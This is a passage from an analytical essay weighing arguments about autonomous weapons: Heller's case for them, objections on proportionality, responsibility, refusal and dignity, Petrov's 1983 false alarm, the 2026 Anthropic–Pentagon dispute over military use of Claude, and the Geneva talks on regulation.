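On the fourth premise, Heller is right that legal judgements often depend on conduct rather than thoughts. A soldier surrenders by recognised signs, such as raising his hands. But the attacker has to see those signs, and a drone's camera may not show them from a distance. As evidence of progress, Heller cites software that sorted photographs of consumer products into a thousand categories with almost 95% accuracy, but those products weren't camouflaged. Software will very probably keep improving, but decoys will improve too.

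The argument is weakest at the fifth premise. Even if people do the weighing badly, machines may not do it well, and many cases have no agreed answer to test them against. An army could give 50 officers and a program the same 100 cases. Where nearly all the officers agreed, the army could count how often the program differed from them. Where the officers split evenly, neither answer would show that the program had judged well. So the conclusion can be tested for observable rules and for clear cases of proportionality, but not for hard cases of proportionality.

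Heller's point about accuracy is stronger. A more precise weapon harms fewer bystanders, so fewer hard cases arise. A charge small enough to wreck only the radar's antenna might spare everyone at the bus. But that benefit comes from precise steering and a smaller warhead, which the weapon would still have if a person chose the target.

### Deliberation and context

Heller relies on psychology's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He cites an estimate that people make almost 95% of their decisions intuitively. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, draws the opposite conclusion from the same distinction. He argues that if quick judgement is unreliable, armies should design weapon controls to give a person time to deliberate. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey helped found, proposed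 three conditions in 2014: the person must understand the situation around the target, have enough time to deliberate, and have a quick way to stop the attack.

The officers who spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza clearly didn't have the time that legal and moral judgement requires. Heller thinks hardly anyone will have that time in future battles, because machines will fight too fast and in groups too large for people to follow. He wants people to certify weapons beforehand, since those who program and activate them decide more calmly than those who fight.

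Both positions rely on judgement exercised without hurry, but they differ on whether someone must exercise it again on the particular target. Certification works well if the people doing it can foresee nearly everything the weapon will meet, as they may for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea. The bus is harder, because it arrives after the time for unhurried judgement has passed. A person with 40 seconds and a video link may do better than the rule about three civilians, or may freeze.

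Sharkey also doubts that machines can distinguish civilians from fighters. Trabucco and Heller list his reasons: poor sensors, no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and a lack of common sense. Better sensors would fix only the first problem. The second comes from the law itself, which defines civilians mainly as people who don't belong to an armed force.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, would rule out autonomous weapons that target people, because whether the law protects someone can depend on conduct, intentions and causes that a person has to assess in the specific attack. Heller answers that a civilian who carries ammunition to soldiers at the front may be attacked whatever his motives. Heller is right, but a camera may show only a man with a box, and someone has to find out whether it holds shells or bread.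 The ICRC's argument is therefore strongest where a person has, or can get, information that the weapon lacks.

### Responsibility and refusal

Critics also say that if an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Heller thinks this problem is overstated and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between soldiers and autonomous weapons. In his view, a weapon doesn't decide anything, because people have already decided what kinds of targets it will attack.

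He is partly right. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a soldier who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter usually isn't a criminal either. With software, though, the mistake may result from choices by an engineer, a tester and a commander, each of whom acted reasonably. An army can reduce this problem without better sensors, by adopting rules that name in advance one officer who must answer for each weapon's use.

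Having people pull the triggers doesn't guarantee accountability. In March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and courts convicted only one officer.

My Lai is also the best-known example of a person stepping in. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. Some soldiers on the ground refused to shoot, but many obeyed. The law in many countries requires soldiers to refuse a plainly unlawful order.

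Refusal can matter even if it is rare. If each of 200 soldiers had an independent 1% chance of refusing an order to massacre civilians, the chance that at least one would refuse would be 87%. One refusal may not stop the killing, but the soldier who refuses can become a witness. Engineers could program a weapon never to attack a hospital, but a government that wanted to attack one could order them to delete that rule, and it would need far fewer people to cooperate than if it relied on soldiers.

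A machine doesn't kill out of revenge. Replacing soldiers with machines would probably reduce the crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative and make it easier to carry out crimes ordered by their superiors.

### Which objections better machines would answer

| Objection | Would better performance answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| Software mistakes civilians for fighters | Yes, if realistic tests show that it no longer does so more often than people |
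| Nobody can predict what the weapon will hit | Largely |
| Software can't weigh proportionality | Only in cases where informed people agree |
| Nobody is responsible for a mistake | No, though there would be fewer mistakes |
| A machine can't refuse an unlawful order | No |
| Being killed by a machine violates human dignity | No |
| Machines make it easier to start a war | No, and better performance could make this worse |

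Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity. He argued that taking a life is so grave that a human being should decide afresh each time, even if a machine would be more accurate. Heller replies that this objection relies on a picture of war as face-to-face combat, whereas artillery crews and bomber pilots rarely see the people they kill. He also accepts that results can't refute the objection, because it doesn't depend on them. But anyone who holds it has to say how many additional civilian deaths they would accept for the sake of dignity. Even some philosophers who find autonomous weapons troubling think that reducing the deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh their objection.

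Heller finds the objection about starting wars the most persuasive. If a democracy can fight without losing soldiers, its voters have less reason to oppose a war. He thinks critics understate the problem, since weapons that also spared civilians would remove another reason for restraint. A weapon could therefore reduce the deaths in each war but increase total deaths by making wars more frequent. Heller points out that most weapons of the past century have also made the decision to fight easier.

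### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

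Petrov's reasoning fits the arithmetic of rare events. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 10,000, and the satellites detected 99% of attacks and raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. An alarm would then be real about 9% of the time. If only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but half of false alarms showed that few, the chance that such an alarm was real would fall to about 0.4%.

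A program given those numbers would have reached the same answer. But somebody would have had to realise beforehand that the number of missiles mattered, and the designers hadn't prepared the system for the clouds. Petrov could use a fact about American strategy that nobody had programmed into the satellites' computer.

Petrov's case shows that a person can catch a machine's error when the stakes are enormous. It can't show how often people do, because he was one officer on one night, and he later said he hadn't been certain. He also may not have prevented a nuclear war, since his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond to a warning. The crew of the USS Stark also assumed that a threat was harmless, and 37 sailors died. Petrov's decision is a good reason to keep a person between a warning and a nuclear launch, because most such alarms are false and a mistaken attack could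 do almost unlimited harm. It is little evidence for or against having a person approve each shot at a drone.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain in March.

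Anthropic said it objected to the use of AI in autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough to be used safely in them, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Better performance would answer this objection, but Anthropic's objection to surveillance rests on people's rights and would apply even to software that worked perfectly.

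The Pentagon replied that restrictions built into a model could make it stop working during an operation and cause deaths. This argument is about reliability, as Anthropic's is, but Anthropic is concerned that a weapon will attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon is concerned that a system won't act when it should. A good test would have to measure both kinds of failure. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also said that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". That objection is about authority, and more reliable software wouldn't settle it.

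The courts have so far disagreed. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the cases involved different statutes. The California judge read the statute in her case as requiring a bad motive, while the Washington majority held that the one before them required only a reasonable finding of risk. Neither court ruled on whether Claude is accurate enough to select targets.

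Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider, and the government urged it on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, citing three earlier cases in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

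### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

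About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result of the talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

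The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest. Better engineering could make a weapon's effects predictable, but a weapon that targets people would still be banned even if it passed every test Heller could ask for. His supporters therefore have good reason to oppose the ban on targeting people, while those who hold the dignity objection have good reason to insist on it.

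In the meantime, the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that some observers and former officers want states to prepare for negotiations outside the convention. Those negotiations would remove the veto, and supporters could probably agree on stricter rules. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the countries that opposed binding rules in Geneva include some of the main producers of these weapons.
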